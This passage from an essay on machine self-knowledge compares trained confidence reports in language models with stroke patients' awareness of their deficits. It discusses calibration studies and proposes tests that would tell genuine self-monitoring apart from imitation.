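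Training can also make a model's statements disagree with each other. About a fifth of responses in that study mentioned a confidence level during the reasoning as well as at the end. After a rival training method that adjusted only the final number, the two levels differed by more than 20 points in 28% of those responses, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on the probe's estimates. A final number can therefore become better calibrated while the model's other statements still contradict it. The functional reply holds only where someone has checked that the statements agree, and it leaves open whether a model believes anything in the sense that a patient does.

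The remaining objection is that a trained report may only imitate self-knowledge. Patients can also imitate it. Before her first video, ED repeated what her doctors had told her about the stroke and said they "must be right", but added that she wasn't so sure. After the second video she said, "I can't move on my own. I wish I could, but I can't."

A functional test on new cases should show whether a model has knowledge or is only imitating it, because memorized answers will fail on unfamiliar questions, as the reports of Izawa's quantized models did when the rounding method changed. The training by Xi and colleagues partly passes this test, since its benefits carried over to new sets of factual questions. Cacioli's result passes it less clearly. He warns that the model may have learned to recognize surface features of the questions it always gets wrong, and he doesn't claim that its underlying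 capacity to monitor itself has changed.

Even a model that succeeds on new questions may have learned only which questions are hard, without using any signal of its own state. To rule this out, researchers would have to alter the internal signal while keeping the question the same, as Tang and colleagues did with single neurons, and find that the stated confidence changes with it. They would also have to let the trained model decline tasks and check whether it now declines the ones it would have failed. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Cacioli ran these tests.
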